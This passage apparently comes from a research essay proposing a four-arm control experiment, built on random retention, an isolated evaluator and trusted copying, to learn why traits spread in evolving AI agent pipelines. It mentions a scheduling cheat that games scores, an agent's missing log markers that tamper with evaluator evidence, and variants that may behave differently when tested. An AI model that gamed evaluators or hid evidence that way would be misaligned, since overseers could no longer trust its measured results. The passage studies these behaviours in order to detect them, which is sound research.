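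- In a third, it can appear as an example but never be a parent.

Comparing the three would show whether the trick spread mainly by inheritance or because the language model copied it from examples.

Replays can explain only outcomes that have already happened, and they are expensive. Ferguson and Lalejini's demonstration used about 36,700 replays to study three populations. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about $22,000, so even 20 full-length replays would cost about $440,000. Developers must also save the system's state during the original run. A conventional system can often repeat a run exactly from the same random seed, but a pipeline that calls a company's language model usually can't, and the company may later change or withdraw the model.

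Removing one component at a time can require fewer resources. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) describes tests that change one part of a pipeline and keep the model, starting program, number of rounds and evaluation budget the same. If a trait stops spreading when developers remove a component, its spread depended on that component.

The reverse inference is less safe, because another component may serve the same function. When researchers disabled the main copying instruction in the soup with arithmetic tasks, programs evolved a different way to copy themselves. Developers should also measure the first appearance of replicators separately from their spread. When Knierim and colleagues limited mergers in the BFF soup, replicators still appeared but could not take over.

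### A control experiment with four arms

An experiment based on these methods could test why a trait spreads in a pipeline. The design below is a proposal, and no published study seems to have run all of it. Each arm, or version of the experiment, changes one thing.

| Arm | What changes | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pipeline | Nothing | |
| Random retention | Chance decides which variants become parents and which the software discards, with as many accepted per round as in the normal arm | Neutral shadows |
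| Unreachable evaluator | The evaluator runs on a separate machine and gathers its own evidence | Protected evaluators |
| Trusted copying | Fixed code outside the variants produces and stores all offspring | Built-in copying in the arithmetic soup |

All four arms start with the same variants and use the same language model and budget. The researchers identify the trait in earlier runs and decide how to recognise it before the experiment starts, to avoid choosing a trait because it happened to spread. They also score every variant on a sealed test that has no effect on retention.

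The random arm has to use the real language model, because labels can't show how often the model introduces or loses the trait. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), language models repeatedly edited programs in 150 chains of 300 steps, and the median chain visited only about ten distinct program structures. Similar programs can therefore keep appearing because of how the model edits.

If a self-modifying agent produces a broken child in the random arm, the software should have the same agent try again, up to a limit. If it picked a new parent instead, agents that produce more working children would still have an advantage. Harmful edits will also accumulate in this arm, since nothing selects against them. The researchers could follow Channon's proposal and reset this arm's archive to match the normal arm's every few rounds.

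Waiting for a rare exploit to appear would take too many runs. If an exploit arises in 2.5% of runs, as the scheduling cheat did, there is a 4.8% chance that 120 runs contain none. An experiment would need fewer runs if each started with ten programs, one of which carries the trait, and it measured only how far the trait spreads. By the formula above, the trait's share of programs in a long run would exceed one third by luck alone about 2.6% of the time. This would happen by chance in three or more of 20 runs about 1.4% of the time.

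### Reading the results

The table assumes that the trait spreads in the normal arm. The first three columns show whether it also spreads in each of the other arms.

| Random retention | Unreachable evaluator | Trusted copying | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The trait tampers with the evaluator or its evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | It raises the score without tampering |
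| No | Yes | No | It helps variants produce more working offspring |
| No | No | No | It needs both access to the evaluator and control over copying |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It spreads by chance, or the language model keeps writing it |

Agent 114's missing log markers would probably give the first pattern if the agent could have offspring. The scheduling cheat should give the second, but so would a real improvement. The sealed test is meant to distinguish the two, since a cheat should score well on the main test and badly on the sealed one, provided the sealed test doesn't have the same flaw. A tendency to make trivial changes could produce the third.

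Ancestry records would help distinguish the two explanations for the last pattern. If most carriers descend from one program, the trait probably spread by chance. If the trait keeps appearing in unrelated lineages, the language model is probably generating it repeatedly.

Trusted copying may also produce worse offspring in general, so the researchers should compare carriers with non-carriers within each arm as well as comparing the arms' best scores. They should look for the trait during the runs, as Ofria eventually did with replication rates in Avida, because variants may behave differently in a separate test. For the same reason, differences between the arms should be as hard as possible for the variants to detect.

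### Parts of the design already in use

Several studies have used something like one of these arms, though mainly to compare performance. In one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first agent made every modification, which resembles trusted copying. In one hyperagent experiment, parents were chosen at random, which is part of the random arm. In *ShinkaEvolve*, choosing parents partly by score worked better than always using the initial program or the best one.

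Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, tested the effect of inheritance more carefully in 1,750 runs on prompt and programming tasks. The language model edited the best version so far in some runs and always edited the starting version in others. Both kinds of run had the same limit on evaluations, and the researchers scored the winners on a test not used in the search. With GPT-4.1 mini, inheritance raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points across seven tasks. Most of these tasks withheld rules that the model had to learn from feedback, which, as Yang and Shi acknowledge, favours methods that accumulate changes.

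Their control removes inheritance but still keeps the highest-scoring version, so it can't replace the random arm. It could supplement the design, because any exploit in these independent attempts must be a new invention. The frequency of exploits would give a rough estimate of the share of honest programs' offspring in which the model writes the exploit (m in the earlier formula for repeated invention). The estimate might be too low if the exploit is easier to write from an advanced program than from the starting one.

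Such controls are rare. Yang and Shi cite their own audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, in which no study had run a random search or a search without inheritance on an equal budget.
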